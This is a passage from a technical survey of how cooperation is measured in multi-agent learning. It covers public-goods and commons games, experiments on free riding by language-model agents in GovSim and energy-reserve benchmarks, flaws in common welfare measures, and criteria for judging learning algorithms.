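| Groups of 4: users choosing "collective" | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Groups of 64: normalised welfare | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Groups of 64: users choosing "collective" | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games. GPT's selfish strategies were the most popular in the linear game (65% of users) and the threshold game (80%), while Claude's were the most popular in the commons game (38%).

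The score of 0.23 in the threshold game is no better than total failure to cooperate, even though it is much higher than the 0.04 in the linear game. In a threshold game with 64 agents, the lowest possible total, which scores 0, occurs when 31 agents contribute and fall one short of the threshold. A group in which nobody contributes therefore scores 0.24. In the linear game, normalised welfare equals the contribution rate, so only 4% of moves were contributions, although 11% of users had asked for collective strategies. Most of those strategies had evidently stopped contributing too.

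The choice of label also predicted welfare poorly in small groups. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in payoff, the share choosing "collective" in the four-agent commons game fell from 56% to 12%, while normalised welfare rose from 0.91 to 0.94. Gemini's selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in groups of four, had become dominant.

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, in which some groups of four consist entirely of collective strategies by chance and earn enough to attract imitators. But their robustness check gives this explanation little support, because the results barely changed when assistants played 16 games per generation instead of 4, even though lucky groupings then mattered less.

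Incentives are another possible explanation for the result in the linear game. Because $k$ stays at 2, each contributed unit returns 0.5 to its owner in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the contributor's net loss per unit nearly doubles. Changing the group size while keeping $k/n$ fixed would separate the effect of group size from that of incentives.

The simulation shows where imitation would lead if users compared only payoffs. Real users also have habits, loyalties and switching costs. The strategies came from small models set to low reasoning effort.

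### Do reasoning models free ride?

Several experiments suggest that models trained to reason at length before answering contribute less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts in the four-agent linear game with $k = 2$, with 100 runs each.

| Ordinary model | Contributed | Reasoning counterpart | Contributed |
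|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Making GPT-4o work through 15 steps before deciding lowered its cooperation rate from 96% to 33%. In repeated games with mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Scoring each model by its own payoff in mixed groups would therefore favor o1, the model that lowered the group's total.

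Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to discipline free riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with $k = 1.6$. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the sanctioning group could also spend tokens from a separate allowance of 20 to reward or punish others. Each token spent gave the recipient 1 token as a reward or took away 3 as a punishment. Per round, each agent earns 40 tokens if everyone free rides and 52 if everyone contributes fully.

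In the table, an agent is a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last column shows what the observed contributions would earn under the game's rules if there were no punishment, calculated as 40 plus 0.6 per token contributed.

| Model | Contribution | Free riders | Payoff per round | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | 51.2 |
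| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | 43.2 |

All four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Welfare does not divide them so neatly, because rewards only move tokens between agents while each token spent on punishment destroys four. GPT-4o contributed less than the other ordinary models but earned the most, since it hardly punished at all. GPT-4o-mini contributed much more than o1-preview and earned less. With high reasoning, o3-mini contributed almost as much as GPT-4o and still ended up below the payoff for universal free riding. (That result and the one for o1-preview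 come from single runs.)

Punishment is not always worth its cost. The option to punish raises final-round contributions by about 12 tokens in human experiments, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found no such gain among language-model agents of any size it tested.

#### Later tests

The difference between reasoning and ordinary models disappeared in newer systems. *CoopEval* used a single-round linear game with three agents and $k = 1.5$, and found that recent models free rode whether or not they reasoned first. Even GPT-4o, which contributed 96% of the time in Li and Shirado's test, free rode about 80% of the time.

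The payoffs cannot explain the change in GPT-4o's behaviour, because a contributed unit returns 0.5 to its owner in both games. At least two differences between the prompts might explain it. *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points, and it had GPT-4o reason step by step, which had lowered contributions in Li and Shirado's experiment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left the agents' goal unstated, so their result shows what models do without one. *CoopEval* tested what models do when told to be selfish, and free riding is the correct answer to that task in a single round.

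Training also affects how often models contribute. In Liu and colleagues' repeated linear game, with a return of 0.4 per unit and the last 40 rounds visible, raw models contributed 57% of the time. The rate was 34% after training on example answers and 31% after further training on preferences or rewards, so most of the decline came with the examples. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared 25 models and found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about equally often with and without extended thinking (26.5% and 28.5%).

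Model size doesn't reliably predict contributions either. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that final-round contributions fell from the full endowment to zero as Qwen3 models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but rose with size in the older Qwen2.5 family. For comparison, Affonso cites an average contribution of 37.7% of the endowment by people in linear public-goods games.

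*CoopEval* also tested whether changing the rules could make selfish agents contribute. Agents could play repeatedly with the same partners, meet new partners who knew their record, delegate their decision to a mediator, or sign contracts that attached payments to actions. The table gives average payoffs in the public-goods game, where each agent gets 1 if all free ride and 1.5 if all contribute. The last column shows the results after a simulated process in which models that earn more become more common.

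| Rules | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| New partners who know the agent's record | 1.05–1.09 | – |
| Repetition with the same partners | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Mediator | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Contracts | 1.44 | 1.50 |

Selection eliminates the little cooperation that remained in the single-round game, but makes cooperation nearly complete under three of the other rules. The repeated game is the most interesting one to compare with Willis and colleagues' simulation, in which selection drove contributions in groups of 64 down to 4%. *CoopEval*'s groups had only three agents, and each could see what the others had done, so responding to a free rider was much easier.

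The average under contracts was high, but the models earned very different amounts. Before selection, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.85, less than it would have earned if everyone had free ridden. Both figures are uncertain (±0.29 and ±0.62).

### Equal rewards and equal work in Cleanup

In the table games, contributing directly lowers an agent's payoff, so the payoff vector shows who contributed. In Cleanup, however, cleaning the aquifer carries no penalty and only takes time the agent could have spent picking apples. Suppose two agents collect 100 apples each in an episode with 300 cleaning actions. They may have cleaned 150 times each, or one may have done all the cleaning while the other left apples for the cleaner. The payoff vector is (100, 100) either way, so total welfare, the Pareto test and every welfare function give the two cases the same score.

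*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) measures the equality of labour separately from the equality of rewards. Each score is one minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled so that it is 0 when one agent gets all the reward or does all the cleaning, whatever the size of the group. With two agents, the score is twice the smaller share.

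Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where half of all attempts to clean fail. Their own method gives each agent a utility that depends on both agents' future returns:

$$u = \big(\alpha R_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

A lower $\alpha$ puts more weight on the other agent, and a lower $\rho$ makes unequal returns less attractive. With the chosen values, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.2$, an agent values returns of 4 each at 4, but returns of 7 for itself and 1 for its partner at only 1.9. The table gives the totals for a 1,000-step episode under this method and three others.

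| What the agents learn from | Total reward | Reward equality | Cleaning actions | Labour equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 180 | 0.00 |
| Average reward of the pair | 180 | 0.06 | 280 | 0.00 |
| Own reward with inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 170 | 0.22 |
| Wei and colleagues' utility | 310 | 0.77 | 300 | 0.74 |

The inequity-averse agents show why both measures are necessary. Their reward equality of 0.60 means that the poorer agent got 30% of the reward on average, but their labour equality of 0.22 means that the agent who cleaned less did only 11% of the work. Wei and colleagues explain that these agents evened out rewards mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner, not because it helped to clean.

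Whether unequal work matters depends on what cleaning stands for. If cleaning wears out a robot or uses fuel, the reward function leaves that out, and the designer could include it there instead. If cleaning has no such effect, a division of labour may be harmless or even efficient, as it seemed to be in some of Mohamed and colleagues' groups. But specialisation brought no benefit in Wei and colleagues' game, where agents that learned from the pair's average reward cleaned about as much as those with the new utility but collected 42% less.

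Labour equality should be reported with the amount of labour, since two agents that clean once each score a perfect 1. The measure also counts attempts, so an agent that fires its cleaning beam at clean water gets credit for work. Averages can also hide differences between runs. In two of the ten inequity-averse pairs, both agents cleaned at least 50 times per episode, while in seven only one did, and in one neither did. With Wei and colleagues' utility, both agents cleaned that often in nine of ten runs of the hard version, but in only six of ten runs of the ordinary game.

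## Scoring commons games

In the linear and threshold public-goods games, every round starts fresh, so an evaluator can score each round separately. In a commons game, the harvest in one round determines how much there is to harvest in the next, so welfare depends on when agents harvest as well as how much.

### A stock that regrows

The commons game used by Willis and colleagues is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose four agents share a stock that starts full, at 16 units. In each round, an agent either restrains itself and takes one-eighth of the current stock, or defects and takes a quarter. If $c$ agents restrain themselves, the amount left is $S' = cS/8$, which then grows to

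$$S_{\text{next}} = \min\left(S' + 2S'\left(1 - \frac{S'}{16}\right),\ 16\right).$$

If all four restrain themselves, they take 2 units each and leave 8. The stock then grows by 8, back to 16, so the group can harvest 8 per round indefinitely. If all four defect, they take 4 each, which empties the stock, and every later round yields 0.

Suppose one agent defects once and everyone shows restraint afterwards. The defector takes 4 units and the others take 2 each, which leaves 6. These grow to 13.5, and the stock then recovers to 14.6, 15.2 and 15.6 as it returns to 16. During the recovery, the group harvests 6.75, 7.28, 7.61 and so on, instead of 8. These shortfalls add up to about 2.8. The defector gained 2 by defecting and bears a quarter of the shortfall, for a net gain of about 1.3. Each of the others loses 0.7, and the group as a whole loses about 0.8.

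The damage rises steeply if several agents defect in the same round.

| Agents defecting in one round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest in that round | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Stock in the next round | 13.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Overall change for each defector | +1.3 | 0.0 | −2.7 | loses all later harvests |
| Overall change for each other agent | −0.7 | −2.0 | −4.7 | – |
| Overall change for the group | −0.8 | −4.0 | −12.9 | loses all later harvests |

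Two defections lower the group's total by about five times as much as one, because regrowth peaks when 8 units are left and changes little near that point. Leaving 6 units instead of 8 reduces regrowth only from 8 to 7.5, but leaving 4 reduces it to 6 and leaving 2 reduces it to 3.5. In the linear public-goods game, by contrast, every additional free rider lowers the total by the same amount.

The incentive to defect also changes with the number of defectors. An agent gains about 0.7 by joining one defector, but would lose about 0.7 by joining two. (This assumes a long game in which everyone restrains themselves after the round in question.)

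### How long the game lasts

In Willis and colleagues' 20-round games, four agents that restrain themselves in every round get a total of 160. The best possible total is 168, which they reach by restraining themselves for 19 rounds and taking the maximum in the last (19 × 8 + 16). Taking the maximum at the end raises the total because stock left after the last round is worth nothing.

The lowest total is 16, when everybody defects in the first round. If the agents then choose restraint for the other 19 rounds, with nothing left to harvest, their cooperation rate is 95%, the same as that of the group that earns 168. With 16 and 168 as the reference values, restraint in all 20 rounds has a normalised welfare of 0.95, although its cooperation rate is 100%.

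The length of the game also affects what a selfish agent should do. Suppose one agent defects in every round while the other three always restrain themselves. Over 20 rounds the defector gets about 46, compared with 40 if it had restrained itself, and the group's total falls from 160 to about 115. But the stock keeps shrinking towards 7.1 units, where the defector's quarter share is only 1.8 per round, less than the 2 it would get from a healthy stock. In a game of more than about 50 rounds, it would do better by always restraining itself, even though the others never retaliate.

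Discounting has a similar effect to shortening the game. If the game never ends, permanent restraint is worth $8/(1-\gamma)$ to the group, and emptying the stock at once is worth 16. Restraint is worth more only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.4$, restraint is worth 13.3, so even a planner who cares equally about all four agents would do better to destroy the resource than to preserve it at 8 per round. A single defection reduces the group's total by about 0.8 without discounting and 0.5 with $\gamma = 0.95$, but increases it by about 0.2 with $\gamma = 0.8$. An evaluator who reports that a group used a commons efficiently therefore needs to state the horizon and the discount factor.

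### Four measures for a commons

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduced the usual measures for this kind of game. Its environment is an early version of Harvest. An empty spot with one or two apples nearby has a 1% chance per step of growing an apple, and the chance rises to 10% with more than four nearby. As in Gathering, agents can fire a beam that removes another agent from play, here for 25 steps.

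For $N$ agents with returns $R_i$ in an episode of $T$ steps, the measures are:

$$\text{efficiency} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}\right], \qquad \text{equality} = 1 - G,$$

$$\text{sustainability} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1N \sum_i t_i\right], \qquad \text{peace} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[NT - \sum_i\sum_t I_{i,t}\right]}{T}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the average time step at which agent $i$ collects a reward, and $I_{i,t}$ is 1 if agent $i$ is out of play at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. $G$ is the Gini coefficient of the returns, as before, and peace is the average number of agents in play. A group that strips the trees early has low sustainability because all its rewards come near the start of the episode.

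Perolat and colleagues trained agents that each learned only from their own reward, and found three phases:

1. Naivety, up to about episode 900. The agents begin by moving at random, so they pick slowly and apples stay plentiful. Efficiency is close to the highest it ever reaches. The agents see no benefit from firing the beam and soon stop, so peace rises.
2. Tragedy, from about episode 900 to 1,500. The agents have become good at finding apples and pick them faster than they regrow. At the low point they collect less than half as many per episode as they did when acting at random.
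3. Maturity, from about episode 1,500 on. The agents learn to fire at one another to keep rivals away from scarce apples, and later do so even when apples are more plentiful. Peace declines steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recover to slightly above their original levels.

The recovery came from constant conflict rather than restraint. Agents that are out of play cannot pick apples, so the conflict reduced the number of harvesters to a level the trees could support. When the researchers disabled the beam, sustainability at the end of training was considerably lower. The first and last phases would score about equally on efficiency, and only the peace score would show that agents in the last phase spent much of their time removing one another.

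Other experiments showed how exclusion affects the distribution of apples. When only one of twelve agents could fire the beam, it took over a small territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than the others, which mostly depleted the rest of the map. When all agents could fire, inequality was greater on maps with walled regions that were easier to defend because they had a single entrance.

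#### Faults in the measures

Papers define "efficiency" differently. Perolat and colleagues describe it as the average of the players' returns, but their formula divides the total return by the number of time steps. If twelve agents collect 100 apples each in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 100 by the description and 1.2 by the formula. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, still report all four measures but define efficiency as the plain sum, which gives 1,200 in this example. All three versions rank algorithms the same way when the number of agents and the episode length are fixed, but readers cannot compare the numbers across papers.

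The equality score divides by total reward, so it fails when the total is zero or negative. Altmann and colleagues' version of Harvest makes this possible, because each of its twelve agents loses 0.01 at each of 250 steps, or 2.5 per episode. If one agent picks every apple, the other eleven each end the episode with a reward of −2.5.

| Apples picked by the one agent | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
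| Total reward | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Equality | 2.83 | undefined | −2.67 |

The apples are distributed as unequally as possible in all three cases, yet the first scores far above 1, the value supposed to mean perfect equality. Computing equality from apples picked instead of reward would avoid the problem, as long as someone picks at least one apple.

The sustainability score depends on when agents collect rewards, not on how large the rewards are. In the 20-round stock game, four agents who always restrain themselves collect something in every round, so they score 10.5. The group with one permanent defector also scores 10.5, although its total reward is 115 instead of 160. Delaying collection raises the score. Agents that stood still for the first 900 of 1,000 steps and then picked apples steadily would score about 950, while agents that picked steadily throughout would score about 500. The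 score is undefined for an agent that never collects anything.

The peace score can be high even when the commons is ruined, because it measures only whether agents are in play. In Perolat and colleagues' experiment, the stock collapsed after the agents had learned not to use the beam.

### Apples left on the map

In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues measure sustainability more directly, by counting the apples left on the map. The suite has three Harvest maps for seven agents. One is open, one has two rooms with a single entrance each, and one has rooms with two entrances, so guarding a room takes two agents. Apples regrow more slowly than in Perolat and colleagues' game, with a chance of at most 2.5% per step.

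The table compares agents trained on their own reward, agents trained on the group's common reward, and agents called altruistic. The altruistic agents were trained with a method based on social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of others' average reward to its own is too low. With the most altruistic setting, this penalty is smallest when the agent earns nothing and the others earn something. Each cell gives the return, followed by the number of apples left.

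| Map | Own reward | Common reward | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 / 0.9 | 420 / 23.7 | 255 / 37.7 |
| One entrance per room | 71 / 1.7 | 338 / 17.6 | 310 / 22.7 |
| Two entrances per room | 69 / 1.4 | 342 / 17.8 | 234 / 25.1 |

The apples-left measure distinguishes the selfish agents from the other two kinds on every map. But it ranks the altruistic agents above those trained on the common reward, although the altruistic agents had lower returns on all three maps. On the open map, they left 59% more apples and had 39% lower returns. Guo and colleagues explain that altruistic agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, and that in extreme cases agents may pick none, which keeps the measure high.

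Moderate altruism didn't help either. On the open map, the return fell from 80 with selfish agents to 68 with agents halfway to full altruism, and rose to 238 only at three-quarters. In Cleanup, agents that kept some individual reward cleaned about as many tiles as those with a common reward, but earned 1,780 compared with the latter's 970.

If an episode has a known end, even the best policy would leave few apples, for the same reason that the best total in the stock game requires everyone to take the maximum in the last round. An evaluator should therefore not treat a higher number of remaining apples as better, but the number can help explain a low return because it shows whether the agents took too much or too little.

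### Language models and the fishing lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on a commons problem in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, learn what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. The agents can therefore catch a combined 50 tons every month for all 12 months. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

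The best model at the time, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53% of runs, and most of the others never did. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33% and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72.

Piatti and colleagues adapted Perolat and colleagues' measures and redefined efficiency as a share of a reference value. They divide the total catch by 600 tons, the amount caught at 50 tons a month, and cap the score at 1. The largest possible catch is actually 650 tons, because the agents can take all 100 tons in the last month. A group that empties the lake in the first month still catches 100 tons, so it scores 0.17, and several of the 2024 models had exactly this score. If efficiency were rescaled so that 0.17 became zero, GPT-4o's score would drop from 0.55 to 0.46.

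Their over-usage measure is the percentage of catches above the sustainable limit. As printed, however, the formula compares each agent's catch with the limit for the whole group. If five agents took 20 tons each, they would empty the lake, but over-usage would be zero because no agent's catch exceeded the group limit of 50 tons.

A group can also sustain the resource and still have low welfare. Five agents who catch 5 tons each per month will never exhaust the lake, but they end up with 300 tons when they could have caught at least 600. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses GovSim without the conversations, reports survival and total catch separately, so a reader would notice the low catch. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines the GovSim measures into one weighted score that emphasises survival and low over-usage. Such a score can rank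 an overcautious group above one that caught more.

#### Newer models that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the newest GovSim results, from tests of eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. In this version, each of the five agents needed 7 units of fish per round. An agent that caught less had to use its savings, and starved if they ran out. Some groups could also propose laws, written as short programs, and vote on them. These laws could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member.

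Rehm varied how much the lake could supply. In the abundant setting, it could supply 50 units per round, well above the 35 that five agents need. In the harshest setting, its capacity shrank until it could supply only 28, enough for four agents. Each row of the table covers 40 runs. A run counts as a success if it lasted all 12 rounds and no agent starved.

| Setting | Successful runs | Average survivors | Efficiency |
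|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance, no laws | 52.5% | 3.1 | 67% |
| Abundance, laws | 75.0% | 4.0 | 76% |
| Fatal scarcity, no laws | 0% | 0.5 | 42% |
| Fatal scarcity, laws | 2.5% | 0.5 | 45% |
| Fatal scarcity, laws and extended reasoning | 27.5% | 0.8 | 43% |
| Fatal scarcity, laws and a reserve of 100 units | 27.5% | 1.4 | 45% |

Laws seemed to help under abundance, but the increase in successful runs was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Even without laws, 72.5% of the abundance runs lasted 12 rounds with at least one agent still active. That is higher than GPT-4o's 53% in 2024, but the new starvation rules make the two figures hard to compare.

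Under fatal scarcity, groups with extended reasoning and groups with a reserve succeeded at the same rate, but for different reasons. All 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had expelled someone, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with a reserve kept all five members. The success score is the same for both outcomes because it counts starvation but not exile. A payoff vector that included only the remaining members would also fail to count exile.

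Without extended reasoning or a reserve, the agents often drafted laws that could have reduced demand but rarely passed them. Across all settings, 17% of proposed laws had a preview that named an agent to be expelled, and only 1.6% of these passed.

### An energy reserve that agents could have saved

GovSim shows whether a group exhausts its resource, but not whether the agents' incentives made this inevitable. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) addresses this by computing what optimisers would do in the same environment.

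Four copies of a model each manage an electricity user with a private battery. Each user has 7.25 kWh of surplus energy by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so together they are 11 kWh short each night. Each can cover its shortfall by drawing on a shared reserve, switching off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buying expensive energy from the grid. The reserve has a capacity of 60 kWh and starts at 30. Like the stock in Willis and colleagues' game, it regrows fastest when it is half full. Heavy use also gradually reduces its capacity.

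The prompt told each agent to maintain its own electricity service for as long as the run lasted. It explained that the reserve was shared and that draining it would reduce its future capacity for everyone, but did not ask them to preserve it. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the run would last 24 rounds.

The researchers varied scarcity by changing only the regrowth rate. They describe each level by the ratio of the group's nightly need to the reserve's maximum regrowth. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can regrow up to 13.75 kWh per round, more than the agents need. At 1.2, it can regrow at most 9.17 kWh.

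The main measure is the reserve gap. If $S^*_t$ is half of the reserve's capacity in round $t$ and $S_t$ is the amount left at the end of the night, then

$$\text{reserve gap} = \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\max(0,\ S^*_t - S_t)}{S^*_t}.$$

A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below the level at which it regrows fastest, and a gap of 1 would mean it was always empty. The table compares the models' results, averaged over ten runs each, with those of the computed optimisers.

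| Need relative to maximum regrowth | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested optimisers, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Self-interested optimisers, γ = 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Self-interested optimisers, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group-wide planner, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

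All three models preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover their needs and depleted it when regrowth could not. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. The same agents that drained the reserve later had to buy energy from the grid, and more than 90% of the energy they bought was purchased in the second half of the run.

#### Why self-interest was enough

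The agents could have avoided depletion, since the planner's policy kept the reserve gap at 0 under the same rules. Doing so did not require concern for the others. Self-interested optimisers, each maximising only its own service, also preserved the reserve at both levels of scarcity when the discount factor was 0.94 or higher.

This is because preserving the reserve costs each agent less than emptying it. In the benchmark, a kWh from the grid costs 1 and switching off a kWh of demand costs 0.5. At a ratio of 1.2, the group needs 1.83 kWh more per round than the reserve can regrow. If the agents share this shortfall by switching off 0.46 kWh each, it costs each of them about 0.23 per round, ignoring wear on the reserve. Once the reserve is empty, nothing regrows, and each agent is short 2.75 kWh per round. This costs it at least 1.38 per round if it switches off demand and 2.75 if it buys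 from the grid.

An agent that cuts back alone bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with three others, so it needs to put more weight on the future than a planner does before saving energy becomes worthwhile. With a discount factor of 0.90, all later rounds together count 9 times as much as the present one, and with 0.95 they count 19 times as much. The planner preserved the reserve even at 0.90, where the self-interested optimisers drained it.

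The models' reserve gaps match those of self-interested optimisers with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the models behaved like impatient optimisers, but do not claim to have measured an internal discount factor, because poor planning or a misunderstanding of regrowth could produce the same behaviour. One of their checks suggests that impatience is not the full explanation. When they combined faster regrowth with higher demand, again at a ratio of 1.2, the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, while optimisers with a discount factor of 0.90 had a gap of 0.19. More reasoning reduced Gemini's gap in the main experiment from 0.46 to 0.10, but did not significantly change the other two models' results.

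The optimisers are approximations too. They use the same fractions for contributions, switched-off demand and withdrawals in every round, and the search for an equilibrium stopped when no agent could improve its result by more than about 5%. They also optimise for a game that never ends, whereas the models' runs ended after 24 rounds.

Energy left in the reserve after round 24 adds nothing to the total for the run, so the policy with the highest 24-round total would probably drain some of the reserve towards the end and have a reserve gap above 0. But the models depleted the reserve too early to fit that policy. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve first ran out, on average, in round 14 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 20 for GPT, and the agents then had to manage without it.

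A low reserve gap does not guarantee high welfare either. Agents that switched off all their flexible demand every night could keep the gap at 0 while going without energy that the reserve could have supplied. The study's other measures (grid energy, deep discharge and lost capacity) also leave out switched-off demand. To compare the models' welfare with the planner's, an evaluator would have to apply the benchmark's costs to the energy the agents bought and the demand they switched off in each run.

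## Judging a learning algorithm by the outcomes it reaches

An outcome depends on the game, the partners and chance as well as on the learning algorithm. An agent that earns 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma may have learned badly, or it may have met a partner that always defects, in which case 1 is the most it could earn. To judge the algorithm, an evaluator has to decide which games and partners to test it with, and what it should achieve in those tests.

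Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, complained that researchers often left their aims implicit. They found five aims in the literature: computing properties of a game, describing how people or animals learn, finding out which learning rules are in equilibrium with one another, controlling a team, and earning high reward for one agent among others. Only the last two concern how an agent should learn, and they need different criteria. An evaluator can judge a team by the value of its joint policy, but has to judge a single agent by its own reward against a stated class of opponents.

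### Equilibrium and Pareto optimality as targets

A common test of a learning algorithm is whether copies of it converge to a Nash equilibrium. The argument for this test is that Nash equilibria are stable. At any other joint policy, at least one agent could gain by changing its own policy, so a capable learner should eventually move away. The test also doesn't require a welfare function.

Shoham and colleagues object that convergence describes how agents play, not what they earn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two learners that converge to the single-round equilibrium earn 1 each per round, while two copies of Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move, earn 3 each.

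Another standard, no-regret learning, does measure earnings. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always taking its best single action, with the other agents' actions held fixed, and the average regret per round must shrink to zero. Suppose an agent always cooperates with a Tit-for-Tat partner. The partner then cooperates in every round, and defecting against those fixed actions would have earned 5 instead of 3, so the agent's regret is 2 per round. An agent that always defects against the same partner has almost no regret but earns only about 1 per round. The calculation doesn't account for the partner cooperating only because the agent did.

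Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes convergence to a Pareto-optimal outcome as a key goal instead. Equilibria often have low welfare, while Pareto optimality is a modest requirement that only rules out outcomes where some agent could do better without another doing worse. Baumann accepts that learners cannot be expected to meet this goal in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, and asks only that agents converge to a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in games that have at least one.

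The requirement that the outcome also be an equilibrium matters because Pareto optimality alone does not rule out agents that few people would want to deploy among strangers. For example, an agent that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma reaches a Pareto-optimal outcome with any partner: (3, 3) if the partner cooperates, (0, 5) if the partner defects, and a point on the line between them if the partner mixes the two. (Baumann writes that Pareto optimality is impossible against a partner that always defects, but (0, 5) meets the usual definition.)

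Baumann also considers a more demanding target, the equilibrium with the highest welfare, and states that this equilibrium is always Pareto optimal. The single-round prisoner's dilemma is a counterexample. Mutual defection is its only equilibrium, and therefore the one with the highest welfare, but mutual cooperation dominates it. The proof that the outcome with the highest total welfare is Pareto optimal only rules out domination by other outcomes in the set being searched. If that set contains only equilibria, an outcome that is not an equilibrium can still dominate the best one.

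Assuming that the game has a Pareto-optimal equilibrium doesn't rescue the claim, as this invented game shows.

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 7, 7 | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |
| D | 8, 0 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| E | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 1 |

The equilibria without randomisation are (D, D) and (E, E). (E, E) is Pareto optimal, because no other outcome gives the row agent as much as 10. (D, D) has a higher total, 12 rather than 11, but it is not Pareto optimal, because (C, C) dominates it. An algorithm that found the highest-welfare equilibrium here would therefore miss the Pareto-optimal one.

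Some researchers call an equilibrium Pareto optimal if no other equilibrium is better for both agents, as in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024). By that definition, mutual defection is Pareto optimal in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because it is the only equilibrium. Readers therefore need to check which outcomes a paper compares.

### Best responses, safety and self-play

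In 2004, Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, combined several standards. They require an algorithm for repeated two-agent games to achieve the following average payoffs, within a small margin and with high probability:

1. Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a stated class, it earns as much as the best response to that opponent.
2. Compatibility: against a copy of itself, it earns at least its lowest payoff among the equilibria that no other equilibrium dominates.
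3. Safety: against any opponent, it earns at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does.

It also has to get there reasonably fast. The number of rounds it needs may grow only polynomially as the margin shrinks.

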